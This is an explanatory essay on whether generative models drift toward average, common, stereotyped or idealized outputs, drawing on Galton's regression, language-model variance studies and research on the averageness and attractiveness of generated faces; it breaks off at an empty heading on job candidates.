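# Regression toward prototypes in generative models and the loss of atypical preferences

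## Averages, common answers, ideals and stereotypes

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text, images or other material and then produces new material of the same kind. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text, and other models draw pictures or compose music. Many researchers suspect that these models tend toward the *prototype*, the version of a thing that stands for its category. When asked for a face, a story or an opinion, a model may produce the average one, the most common, the most liked or the most stereotyped. Critics complain that the outputs vary too little and that the models poorly serve people with atypical preferences, meaning preferences that few people in the population share. Evidence for one of these complaints is usually not evidence for the other, though writers often treat it that way.

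Xie and Xie (2025) make the most general complaint about variety in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*. They argue that generative models are inherently prone to "regression toward the mean", meaning that their output varies less than the real thing.

In the first of two demonstrations, they gave ChatGPT facts about 6,041 respondents to a long-running American survey and asked it to predict each person's income in 2004. When ChatGPT had only age, race and gender, its predictions varied much less than the true incomes did. They varied more when it also had occupation and income from five earlier years. In the second demonstration, they took 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers and had ChatGPT write new ones from the subject alone, from the title, from a summary, or from the full abstract with a request to polish it. The new abstracts resembled one another more than the originals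 did, and ChatGPT came close to the original variety only when it had the full abstract.

The income test proves less than it seems to, because it asks for a prediction, and good predictions always vary less than the things they predict. Xie and Xie themselves use the formula that shows why. For a quantity Y and some known context c,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | c]) + E[Var(Y | c)]

The total variance is the variance between contexts plus the average variance within them. Suppose two occupations pay 30 and 50 on average (in thousands), with equal numbers of workers and a variance of 400 inside each. The total variance is 100 + 400 = 500. A forecaster who knows only the occupation minimizes expected squared error by always answering with its average, 30 or 50. Those answers have a variance of only 100, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A model that instead drew an income at random from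 people in the same occupation would reproduce the full variance of 500 but predict less accurately. The abstracts are better evidence because ChatGPT was not asked for the most likely abstract.

Newer comparisons mostly support the claim. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 published psychology experiments into a form that both people and models can take, then compared the spread of each model's repeated answers to a question with the spread among human participants. GPT-5.2 recovered 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 among one model's answers to a prompt, against 0.657 among people's, on a scale where 1 means the same content. In Basque, however, the human answers clustered more tightly than the models'. *How Human-Like Are Large Language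 Models?* (2026), a comparison of 67 linguistic features, also found mixed results: models generally varied less than people in four of five kinds of text, but more in spoken conversation.

The two studies of repeated answers compare many runs of one model with answers from several different people. A single person who answered the same question ten times would also repeat themselves. The comparison is fair when one model does the work of many people, as when millions of users ask it similar questions, but much less fair for judging the model as an individual writer.

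### Regression in Galton's sense

The phrase "regression toward the mean" comes from statistics, where it describes an effect that need not reduce variety. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), the Victorian scientist Francis Galton compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale and averaged each couple into a "mid-parent". Children deviated from the population average by two-thirds as much as their mid-parents did, so mid-parents three inches above average had children about two inches above it. Regression also occurred in the other direction, with the mid-parent of an unusually tall man deviating, on average, only a third as much as he did.

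Although the heights of families regress toward the average, the population doesn't grow more uniform, because children of similar parents still differ from one another. Galton explained this balance with arithmetic. Half the population stood within 1.7 inches of the average, and half the children of similar parents stood within 1.5 inches of their own group's average. These figures can be added once they are squared. The population's squared spread is 1.7² = 2.89. Averaging two parents halves that, and regression multiplies it by (2/3)², which leaves 0.64. The variation among children of similar parents adds 1.5² = 2.25, which brings the total back to 2.89. Galton called the process that narrows the spread "concentrative" and the one that widens it "dispersive". He later noted in *Natural Inheritance* (1889) that the proportions of tall and short people tend to stay constant from one generation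 to the next.

Variance falls when predictions replace real values and leave out the scatter of individuals around those predictions. If each child's height in Galton's data were replaced with the best guess from the parents' heights, half the population would be within 0.8 inches of the average, instead of 1.7. The income predictions show the same kind of narrowing.

*Francis Galton's regression towards mediocrity and the stability of types* (Krashniak and Lamm, 2021) shows that Galton went on explaining regression by a process of inheritance, though textbooks often credit him with the purely statistical account. The paper traces that account to a dispute among biologists in the early 1900s. On this account, regression appears between any two measurements that correlate imperfectly, because an extreme first result is usually due partly to chance, and the chance does not repeat. An experimenter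 who has a model imitate the ten strangest stories in a collection and finds the imitations less strange may therefore have found only this statistical effect. To show a loss of variety, the experimenter has to compare the spread of the whole collection with the spread of imitations of every story in it.

### Four meanings of "prototype"

The mean is also only one of the places toward which outputs might drift.

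A prototype may be the *average*, such as 68¼ inches for the height of the people Galton studied. Or it may be the *most common case*, such as being 19 to 44 years old, the largest age group among Florida residents.

The prototype may be a *stereotype*. According to *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016), a trait t comes to mind for a group G when Pr(t | G) / Pr(t | −G) is high, meaning that the trait is much more common in G than in a comparison group, −G. People picture Floridians as old, although only about 17% are over 65, because that is the age bracket in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States. Similarly, people picture the Irish as red-headed, although only 10% are. A stereotype can therefore change when the comparison group changes, even if the group itself does not.

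Finally, a prototype may be the *ideal*, the version people think best, which may be rare or may not exist. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day (3.36), the ideal number (1.85), and the first number that came to mind (3.25). Across 36 such quantities, the first answer fell on the ideal side of the average in 24. This result should be read with caution because many of the first answers were near 3 whatever the question. For the calories a person eats in a day, GPT-4's first answer was 3.7, which counted as a move toward the ideal because its average was 2,400 and its ideal 2,000. Their other experiment is more convincing. They invented a hobby, "glubbing", gave the model a hundred people's weekly hours with a grade for each, and varied whether more hours earned better or worse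 grades. The model's answers shifted toward the better-graded side.

A population's average, most common answer, ideal and stereotype can all differ. Suppose half of a population wants a spice level of 0 in a dish and half wants 10. The average is 5, which suits nobody, and the most common preference is a tie between 0 and 10. If only a tenth of the neighbouring population wants 10, then 10 is this population's stereotype, because it is more common here than there. The ideal could be any number, since it depends on what people admire rather than what they ask for. A model that always answered 10 would show as little variety as one that always answered 5, but it would satisfy half the population instead of nobody.

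### How training shapes the answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token across a huge body of text. It continues text well but is an awkward assistant. For example, it may follow a question with more questions.

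*Post-training* turns the model into an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes three common stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In *preference tuning*, it learns from comparisons in which people, or models used in their place, have picked the better of two answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for correct answers to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems.

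Preference tuning often works through a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a single score. Developers fit it so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they passed over, and then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. (Some methods learn from the comparisons directly and skip the separate scorer.) The scores inherit whatever the raters had in common, including any typicality bias, a taste for familiar wording when quality is equal. They are also imperfect, and unrestrained training on them yields text that scores well and reads badly. So developers usually add a *KL penalty*. Training then maximizes

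average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far tuning has moved the model's probabilities from their original values. It is the average, over the tuned model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability after tuning to its probability before. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less the reward changes it.

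When someone uses the model, a setting called temperature also sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each pick. If three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives the most likely answer.

Xie and Xie blame low temperatures for part of the lost variety, but they think some loss is inevitable because a model with finitely many parameters cannot represent endlessly varied people. This argument looks too strong. Finite capacity limits how much a model can represent about a particular person, but it does not prevent varied output. For example, a mean and a variance are enough to generate heights with a realistic spread. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the inevitability claim, arguing that it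 confuses the distribution a model has learned, including rare patterns, with the samples that a particular product draws from it. Bland output usually results from choices such as low temperature, post-training that favors generic phrasing, and giving everyone the same standing instructions.

The *CogGym* results bear on both positions. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so a low temperature cannot explain why their models repeated themselves. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people's answers would be distributed, its estimates were much closer to the human data than its own repeated answers were. On text experiments, the median distances were 0.11 for the estimates and 0.29 for the repeated answers, where 0 is a perfect match. With only ten runs per question, even a model that sampled faithfully would show some distance from the human data. Still, the gap suggests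 that models can describe variety that their answers do not show, as Lin's distinction would predict. The gap does not show whether the narrowing begins in post-training or earlier, because Lin counts post-training as a product choice even though it changes the model itself.

### One hundred people in distress

An assistant can vary its responses without giving each person the one they want. In an invented example, a hundred distressed people write to an assistant. Sixty want advice, thirty want someone to listen, and ten want to be left alone, but their messages look the same.

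Suppose the assistant has no information about the person and picks its reply at random in the population's own proportions, 60/30/10. An advice-seeker gets advice 60% of the time, a person who wants to be heard gets that 30% of the time, and a person who wants to be left alone gets that 10% of the time. The expected share of people who get what they wanted is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 46%

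An assistant that always gives advice suits 60% of users. It does better on average than the first assistant, but it has no variety and never suits the other 40%. Lowering the first assistant's temperature makes it behave more like the second, and at 0.5 it suits about 53%.

The ordering does not depend on these particular numbers. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, matching the population satisfies a fraction of people equal to the sum of the squared shares, which can never exceed the largest share. So training that rewards average satisfaction, without information to distinguish one person from another, pushes toward a single answer even when every rater is honest and the data are perfectly representative. A KL penalty counteracts this. Moving from 60/30/10 to constant advice gains 0.14 in satisfaction and incurs a penalty of β ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51β. With satisfaction as the reward,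 constant advice scores higher than keeping the 60/30/10 mix whenever β is below about 0.27.

Adding variety is a poor fix. An assistant that gave each of the three replies a third of the time would suit only 33% of people overall. The ten who want to be left alone would do better than before, but would still get the wrong reply two times in three.

A third assistant first asks what the person wants. If people answer truthfully and the assistant complies, it can suit all hundred. Being asked is also a burden, particularly for someone who wants to be left alone. The assistant then gives advice to sixty people, offers to listen to thirty and leaves ten alone. The random assistant gives these replies in the same proportions, on average, but suits 46%. No measure of variety applied to the replies alone could distinguish the two assistants, because they differ in who receives which reply.

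Rare outputs and rare preferences therefore need to be measured separately. A rare output can serve a common wish. One of Lin's examples is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. A professional would almost never have chosen this move, but it served the ordinary goal of winning the game. Conversely, a rare preference may call for an ordinary output. The ten people who want to be left alone need a short, conventional reply that any assistant can write, but an assistant that always gives advice will never send it.

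## Testing whether generated faces are too average

Faces are a good place to look for a pull toward the average because psychologists had a theory of typical and unusual faces long before computers could generate convincing ones. The psychologist Tim Valentine published it in 1991. *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) describes his model, also called face-space, as a space in which each face is a point and similar faces lie close together. The dimensions are the ways faces differ, such as head width, the distance between the eyes, or age. Valentine did not specify the dimensions or their number, but he assumed that faces follow a bell curve on each one. The average face therefore lies at the center, where faces are most densely packed, and the density falls with distance from it.

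This arrangement explains why people remember distinctive faces better. People always perceive faces with some error, and more so when the face is upside down or seen only briefly. Near the center, where typical faces crowd together, even a small error can lead to confusion with a neighboring face. Farther out there are few neighbors, so the right face is probably still the nearest. *Face-Space Models of Face Recognition* (Valentine, 1999) reports that in memory experiments, people are better at recognizing distinctive faces they have seen than typical ones, and less likely to mistake a new distinctive face for one they have seen. People are also faster with typical faces when they have to tell intact faces from jumbled ones. This is evidence against the explanation that distinctive faces simply attract more attention, which would make people faster with them in every task.

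The theory has two versions. In the norm-based version, the mind stores each face as a direction and distance from an average face. In the exemplar-based version, it stores only the faces themselves, and similarity depends on the distance between them. The two make similar predictions because in both, faces become sparser farther from the center. Caricatures once seemed to favor the norm-based version, because exaggerating how a familiar face differs from the average can make it easier to recognize, as expected if its direction from the average identifies it. Later work showed that an exemplar model can produce the same effect. In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (2022), Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues had 26 people arrange 232 pairs of computer-generated faces by how different they looked. The plain distance between two faces predicted these judgments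 well, and direction from the average added little. Generated faces can be too close to the average under either version, because measuring their distance from it does not require the mind to store an average.

### Average faces are rare

In a face-space with many dimensions, most faces lie far from the center, although drawings of face-space, which usually have two dimensions, show most of them gathered around the middle. Suppose a face has k independent coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its squared distance from the center is the sum of the k squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the distance is typically about √k.

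With 50 dimensions, real faces lie about 7.0 from the center, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and about 95% of them fall between 5.7 and 8.5. In two dimensions, 39% of faces would lie within a distance of 1 from the center, but in 50 dimensions practically none do. The center is still the densest point, but there is far more space farther out. Plenty of people have a nose of roughly average length, but hardly anyone is close to average on 50 unrelated features at once. Fifty is a reasonable example because Jozwik and colleagues found that the first 50 dimensions of a statistical model built from 200 head scans predicted people's judgments almost as well as all 199.

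Burton and Vokey (1998), in *The Face-Space Typicality Paradox*, used this reasoning to resolve a puzzle. The two-dimensional picture suggests that most faces should receive high ratings for typicality, yet raters put most faces in the middle of the scale and few at either end. A space with many dimensions predicts exactly that. With 1,000 dimensions, all faces would lie about 32 standard deviations from the center, which is the square root of 1,000. (Valentine and colleagues, retelling the argument, give the distance as 1,000, apparently a slip.)

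If a generator shrinks every coordinate by a fifth, no single feature looks odd. A nose that was one standard deviation longer than average, for example, is now 0.8 standard deviations longer. But a typical face's distance from the center falls from about 7.0 to 5.6, which is two standard deviations inward and closer than about 98% of real faces. In two dimensions, the same shrinkage would move a typical face inward by less than 0.4 standard deviations. Small losses on many features can therefore add up to an abnormally average face.

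Distance from the center is not a measure of variety, however. For any set of generated faces,

average squared distance from the real center = total variance of the set + (distance between the set's own center and the real center)²

A test for lost variety has to measure how much the generated faces vary around their own center, as well as their distance from the average real face. A generator that produced the same distinctive face every time would score as far from average but have no variety.

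### Sampling settings that reduce variety

Generated faces may be too average because of what the model learned, or because of a setting that someone chose when producing them. Many studies of faces use StyleGAN, a family of generative adversarial networks (GANs). Training a GAN pits two networks against each other: one produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. StyleGAN converts random numbers into a list of numbers, w, that determines the face, and then draws it. Before the drawing step, the user can apply *truncation*:

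w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average list. When ψ is 1, nothing changes. When it is 0.8, every deviation from the average shrinks by a fifth, and when it is 0, every sample is the same face. Ivory and Nightingale (2026) explain in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* that truncation improves image quality but reduces variety. Its role is similar to that of lowering a language model's temperature. The numbers in w are not the dimensions of face-space, though, so a ψ of 0.8 may not necessarily shrink deviations in visible features by exactly a fifth.

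Truncation also affects groups unequally if the training data contain more of one group than another. Suppose 69% of the training faces belong to one group and 31% to another. The overall average then lies nearer to the larger group's average. With ψ at 0.8, the larger group's average moves toward the smaller group's by about 6% of the gap between them, while the smaller group's average moves toward the larger group's by about 14%, more than twice as far.

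Diffusion models work differently. They start with random noise and remove it in steps, estimating at each step which part of the image is noise. Many of them use *classifier-free guidance*, which makes this estimate twice, with the user's prompt and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

When s is 1, this is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Higher values produce images that fit the prompt more obviously but vary less. In an idealized form, guidance draws an image x with a probability proportional to

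p(x | prompt) × [p(x | prompt) / p(x)]^(s − 1)

The ratio in brackets is high for images that are much more common under the prompt than in general. It closely resembles the ratio that defines a stereotype, so guidance can favor the stereotype over the average. For example, suppose a facial feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across all images, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 among images that fit the prompt. If both follow bell curves and s is 3, the guided images have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. They have half the variance of the images that fit the prompt, and their mean is farther from the overall average. A test that only checks whether faces are near the center of face-space would miss this loss of variety.

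### The hyperrealism experiments

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, brought face-space into the study of generated images, using faces from StyleGAN2, which newer generators have since surpassed. They first reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which 315 people judged whether faces were real or generated. Participants judged generated White faces to be real 69.5% of the time, but real White faces only 52.2% of the time. For non-White faces, the two rates were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%.

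In a new experiment, 124 White Americans each judged 100 White faces, half of them generated. They called the generated faces human 65.9% of the time and the photographed ones 51.1%. Miller and colleagues named this effect *hyperrealism*. Guessing would have produced equal rates for the two kinds of face, so participants could partly tell them apart, but they tended to label them the wrong way round. Those who mistook the most generated faces for real ones tended to be more confident.

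Miller and colleagues classified a random sample of 1,046 faces from StyleGAN2's training set, and about 69% were White, according to their supplement. They reasoned that the generator had therefore learned the regularities of White faces best and exaggerated them, so its White faces would cluster near the center of face-space. Such faces should look more average, familiar and attractive than real ones, and be less memorable.

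To test this, they had 610 other people rate the same 200 faces without knowing that any were generated. Each person rated one of 14 attributes:

- distinctiveness, memorability, familiarity and attractiveness, which came from face-space theory;
- proportions, symmetry, smoothness of skin, liveliness of the eyes, eye contact, expressiveness, genuine happiness, lighting and image quality, which participants in the previous experiment had mentioned as clues;
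- age, as a control.

All four predictions from face-space theory held. The generated faces averaged 39.9 for distinctiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, while the photographs averaged 52.6. The generated faces also differed less from one another in distinctiveness, with a standard deviation of 6.1 compared with 7.6 for the photographs. Moving every face a fifth of the way toward the center of face space would reduce both the average distance from the center and the spread of those distances. But the ratings don't measure distance directly, and other changes to the faces could produce the same pattern.

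Miller and colleagues then looked for the attributes that had misled people. Their statistical model separated how much each attribute differed between generated and real faces from how much it influenced people's judgments. Distinctiveness differed a great deal (standardized coefficient 0.68) but had almost no influence of its own on judgments (0.01), so averageness was a valid clue that participants did not use. Good proportions misled them most, followed by familiarity and low memorability. Participants took all three as signs of a real person. Attractiveness, symmetry and consistent lighting pushed them toward the right answer. A computer classifier that used all 14 rated attributes identified 94% of the faces correctly, so the ratings contained enough information to do much better than participants did.

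The result for averageness is less clear than it looks because the model held the other 13 attributes constant, including familiarity, memorability and proportions. If averageness makes a face look familiar and well proportioned, the estimates for those attributes would include its influence. The total effect of a face being real rather than generated was −0.41, and −0.22 of that remained unexplained after the model accounted for all 14 attributes.

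### Measuring distance from the average

Ratings depend on what raters notice, so later studies measured faces directly. *AI-generated faces show lower morphological diversity than real faces do* (Boudníková and Kleisner, 2024) compared photographs of 197 European men with 200 generated male faces, all with neutral expressions. The generated faces varied less in shape and were more symmetrical. The smaller variation in shape is direct evidence of lost variety because it does not depend on how close the faces are to an average.

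*Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) used neural networks trained to recognize people to test whether generated faces are closer to the average than real ones. Such a network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, which gives its position in a "face-space" where pictures of the same person lie close together. Generated faces lay closer to the center of this space than real ones. The space may resemble a human one, since Jozwik and colleagues found that a network trained on face recognition predicted people's judgments of dissimilarity at least as well as any of the other 15 models they tried. The networks in *Too good to be true* could still have responded partly to lighting or image quality rather than to the faces.

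Dunn and colleagues also compared how well generated faces were spotted by 36 "super-recognizers", people with exceptional ability to recognize faces, and 89 motivated people without that ability. The super-recognizers classified 57.3% of 200 White faces correctly and the others 50.7%, which is about chance (Dolan, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, 2026). The closer a face was to the center, the more likely super-recognizers were to call it generated. The other participants showed no such pattern and relied more on age, tending to judge older-looking faces as real. The groups overlapped considerably, and some ordinary participants outperformed super-recognizers (UNSW, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, 2026).

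These faces came from StyleGAN2 as well. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that super-recognizers did better than ordinary participants with faces from its successor, StyleGAN3. They also trained people to spot flaws such as badly drawn hair or the wrong number of teeth. The training helped both groups about equally, which suggests that super-recognizers had not already been relying on such flaws. They could be using averageness instead, but the result does not show which clue they use.

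Ivory and Nightingale compared the shapes of faces in 400 photographs, 400 StyleGAN2 images and 400 images from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, divided equally among men and women in four racial groups. They used software to locate 478 points on each face, lined the faces up, and computed the average photographed face for each of the eight groups. They then measured how far every face was from its group's average. The mean distance was 0.053 for photographs, 0.046 for StyleGAN2 faces and 0.047 for Firefly faces. The true gap is probably slightly larger, because each photograph was included in the average it was measured against.

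The generated faces were 11% to 13% closer to the average, but this was only about half a standard deviation, much less than the two standard deviations in the 50-dimensional example. Part of the reason is that real facial measurements are neither independent nor equally variable. The photographs' distances had a standard deviation of 0.014, about a quarter of their mean, as expected from about seven independent dimensions. With 50, it would be a tenth. A 13% shrinkage, which would be conspicuous in the 50-dimensional example, is therefore modest here, and most generated faces fall well within the range of real ones.

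### Averageness, realism and trust

Generated faces are somewhat more average than real ones. If this made them convincing, the most average generated faces should fool people most often. Ivory and Nightingale tested this using existing judgments of the same images. They found no significant relationship between a face's averageness and how often people classified it correctly in any of the 24 combinations of source, gender and race. They measured only the shape of the face, so average skin or hair might still make a difference. But the result is evidence against the simplest account of hyperrealism, in which a face looks real because its shape is close to the average.

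More average faces received higher ratings for trustworthiness in ten of the 24 combinations and lower ratings in one, photographs of East Asian men. The other 13 showed no significant relationship. The strongest relationship was for White women generated by StyleGAN2, whose ratings on a seven-point scale rose by 0.66 for each standard deviation of averageness.

Positive relationships appeared in five of eight groups for StyleGAN2 faces and in three for Firefly faces. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that truncation may explain the difference, because it confines GAN faces to a region that people find trustworthy, while diffusion models retain natural variation. Their measurements don't fit this explanation well, because Firefly's faces were not significantly less average than StyleGAN2's and varied slightly less in their distance from the average. Diffusion models may not use truncation, but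 guidance can also reduce their variety.

Other recent experiments did not reproduce the earlier pattern. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) used diffusion models and a racially diverse set of faces. Its participants judged photographs to be real more often than generated faces and rated the photographs as less distinctive. Miller and colleagues had found the opposite on both measures. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026), participants remembered generated faces better than real ones, although face-space theory predicts that average faces are harder to remember. Either those generated faces were not unusually average, or something else made them memorable.

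*Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that hyperrealism comes from prototypical White faces. Gauthier paired faces generated by ChatGPT-4o with poor-quality webcam photographs of real people. In the first study, with 68 participants, the two faces in each pair differed in race and gender. In the second, with 101 participants, they matched, which made the generated face's more polished look stand out. Most participants in both studies mistook generated faces for real ones, and not only when the faces were White. They did so significantly more often in the second study. Because the faces were the same in both studies, how close they were to the average cannot explain the increase.

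Most of Gauthier's participants could tell the two kinds of image apart very well. They erred in deciding which kind was real, and people who were better at recognizing objects in general made this mistake less often. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that people sorted faces partly correctly but reversed the labels. However, Gauthier deliberately used poor photographs, so the polish of the generated images may have mattered more than it would have beside good photographs. Her results show that hyperrealism can occur for reasons other than averageness, but she did not measure whether generated faces have normal variety.

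### How the choice of images affects the result

The evidence that generated faces are too average comes mostly from StyleGAN2 and from images that researchers selected. Miller and colleagues used faces that had been screened for obvious flaws. Screening makes sense in a study of deception, since a fraudster would also discard a face with a distorted ear. But faces far from a GAN's average are more likely to have flaws, so screening probably removes unusual faces too and makes the generator's output seem more average than it is.

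Matching has the opposite effect, because the researchers who assembled these images chose each photograph to resemble a generated face as closely as possible. A photograph that resembles an unusually average face will tend to be more average than one picked at random, which hides part of the difference. Determining which bias is larger would require the discarded images and a random sample of photographs. The photographs also came from StyleGAN2's own training set, which was collected from Flickr. A generator could reproduce that set perfectly and still underrepresent people who rarely appear on Flickr.

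The sampling settings are also unknown. Miller and colleagues took their StyleGAN2 faces from the same earlier collection as Ivory and Nightingale, and neither paper reports the value of ψ. Ivory and Nightingale also report no guidance setting for Firefly, which is a proprietary model. The faces could therefore be average because of training, a sampling setting, or both.

These studies also provide little evidence about whether generators serve people with atypical preferences, because StyleGAN2 produces faces from random numbers, without a request that could express a preference.

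An experiment could separate the causes of averageness by comparing every generated image, with none discarded, to photographs drawn at random from the training data. Researchers would generate faces from the same random numbers at several values of ψ and measure both their distance from the average real face and their spread around their own center. If the generated faces matched the photographs when ψ was 1, truncation would explain the difference at lower values. If they were still too average, the cause would be the generator or its training. With a diffusion model, researchers would vary s instead and keep the prompt the same. They would compare the images with photographs that fit the prompt, since guidance can reduce variety without bringing faces closer to the overall average.

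## Testing whether generated faces follow one standard of beauty

If generated faces are too average, they may also be too beautiful, because people tend to find averaged faces attractive. Galton noticed this in 1878. He had superimposed photographs of criminals, hoping to reveal a criminal type, and found that the composite was better looking than the individual faces. But the average and the ideal are different prototypes, and an image model could drift toward either.

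Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman tested Galton's observation in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average* (1990). They used a computer to blend photographs of young men and women into composites of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 faces, and 300 judges rated the composites and the originals. The 32-face composites scored highest. Blending also smooths the skin, which might raise the ratings, but later experiments found the same effect with line drawings. In 1994, David Perrett and colleagues showed that a face can be more attractive than the average. People preferred a composite of attractive women's faces to a composite of women's faces in general, and they liked it even more after the researchers exaggerated the differences between the two.

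Both findings make sense in a face-space with many dimensions. Suppose faces have 50 independent coordinates, as in the earlier example, and attractiveness falls with distance from an ideal face 2 units from the center. A typical real face is then about √(50 + 4) = 7.3 units from the ideal. Averaging 32 random faces divides their squared distance from the center by 32, so the composite is about √(50/32 + 4) = 2.4 units from the ideal. The composite is therefore more attractive than practically every real face, even though the ideal is not at the center.

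Among real faces, closeness to the average only weakly predicts attractiveness ratings. López and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, compared the shapes of 597 photographed faces with the average for each person's race and gender. Faces closer to the average tended to receive higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.268, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. López and Triesch also trained networks, without attractiveness ratings, to compress faces into 128 numbers and rebuild them. Closeness to the group average in this compressed space predicted ratings only slightly better, with correlations of about 0.28 to 0.32. A single direction through the space predicted the ratings of new faces much better, with a correlation of about 0.53. The direction had an advantage in this comparison because López and Triesch fitted it to ratings but did not fit the distances.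 Still, the result agrees with Perrett's finding that the most attractive faces differ from the average in a consistent way.

These figures give a rough estimate of how attractive generated faces would be if averageness were the only cause. Ivory and Nightingale found that generated faces were about half a standard deviation closer to the average than photographs. With a correlation of 0.268, that predicts a gain in attractiveness of only about 0.13 standard deviations. Researchers have measured much larger gains.

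### An audit of 27 image generators

Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026. Their prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic or national labels with two sexes and eight occupations. Some prompts left out one of these, and none mentioned beauty. They compared the resulting 51,300 faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three neural networks that score attractiveness. Two of the networks, SCUT and MEBeauty, were trained on people's ratings of faces. The third, CelebA/SwinFace, was trained on photographs of celebrities labeled as attractive or not, and served as a check.

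On average, the generated faces scored 1.23 standard deviations above the photographs on SCUT, 0.94 on MEBeauty and 0.43 on CelebA/SwinFace. Professional fashion models scored higher than the generated faces, but 23% of the generated faces, and 37% of those from prompts for women, scored above the median fashion model on the two main measures.

Alvero and colleagues then had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the images on a seven-point scale, with hair, clothing and background cropped out. The photographs averaged 3.10. People found the generated faces significantly more attractive than the photographs for all 23 generators that had at least ten images in the sample. The differences ranged from 0.34 points for Stable Diffusion 3 to 2.06 for GPT Image 1.5.

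The size of the gap depends on the choice of photographs. Most came from FairFace, a collection of everyday pictures. The average advantage of generated faces nearly vanished against MEBeauty photographs, which were assembled for beauty research, at 0.06 standard deviations on SCUT and 0.02 on MEBeauty. It rose to 1.98 and 1.08 against the plain portraits of the Chicago Face Database. Generated faces are therefore more attractive than everyday photographs of ordinary people, but not necessarily more so than the pictures people choose to publish.

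Although the generated faces had a higher average attractiveness than the photographs, they also varied more in attractiveness, with 1.53 times the variance on SCUT and 2.79 times on MEBeauty. Some of this variance comes from pooling different systems, but the systems' individual averages suggest that pooling adds only about 0.35 and 0.6 to those figures. A typical system's faces were therefore at least as varied in attractiveness as the photographs, though the prompts guaranteed some variety by naming many groups and jobs. These figures also don't measure how much the faces differed in appearance, since faces with the same attractiveness score could be nearly identical or look nothing alike.

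### Conflicting evidence about newer systems

According to the automated measures, the gap is closing. According to people, it is not:

| System | Automated gap (standard deviations, average of three measures) | Human gap (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
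| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |

The human figures rest on only 20 to 59 images per system. Sampling error could easily explain the small fall between OpenAI's two systems, but it would not easily explain the rise from Midjourney v6 to v8.

People's ratings are the better measure because attractiveness is a human judgment, which the networks only approximate. SCUT's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.48, just short of the 0.50 that Alvero and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum. The researchers suggest that networks trained on real photographs may miss whatever makes newer synthetic faces appealing, but they did not test this. An auditor with only the automated scores would have wrongly concluded that some of the newest systems had solved the problem.

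### Differences by race

Averaged over all systems and measures, faces from prompts for White people scored highest for attractiveness, and those from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people scored lowest. White faces ranked first on SCUT and Korean faces ranked first on MEBeauty, but the same three groups ranked lowest on all three measures, with Nigerian faces last. White faces outscored Black and Nigerian ones in every system on both main measures.

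The scoring networks might be biased, so Alvero and colleagues applied them to photographs of real people. On SCUT's scale, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 for photographs and 0.61 for generated faces. On MEBeauty's, it was 0.38 and 0.74. They also calculated how much higher generated faces scored than photographs within each race, which cancels out any fixed number of points that a network adds for White faces. The increase was larger for White faces than for Black faces on all three measures. This check would not detect a network that responds more strongly to the same improvement, such as smoother skin, on a White face than on a Black one.

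After Alvero and colleagues adjusted for skin lightness, age, weight, hair, makeup and other measurable features, 77% of the gap in attractiveness scores between White and Black faces remained on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty. The gap disappeared on CelebA/SwinFace, but the network that produced the attractiveness scores also produced most of the features used in the adjustment, so adjusting for them may have removed the scores' own signal.

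### Effects on real job candidates

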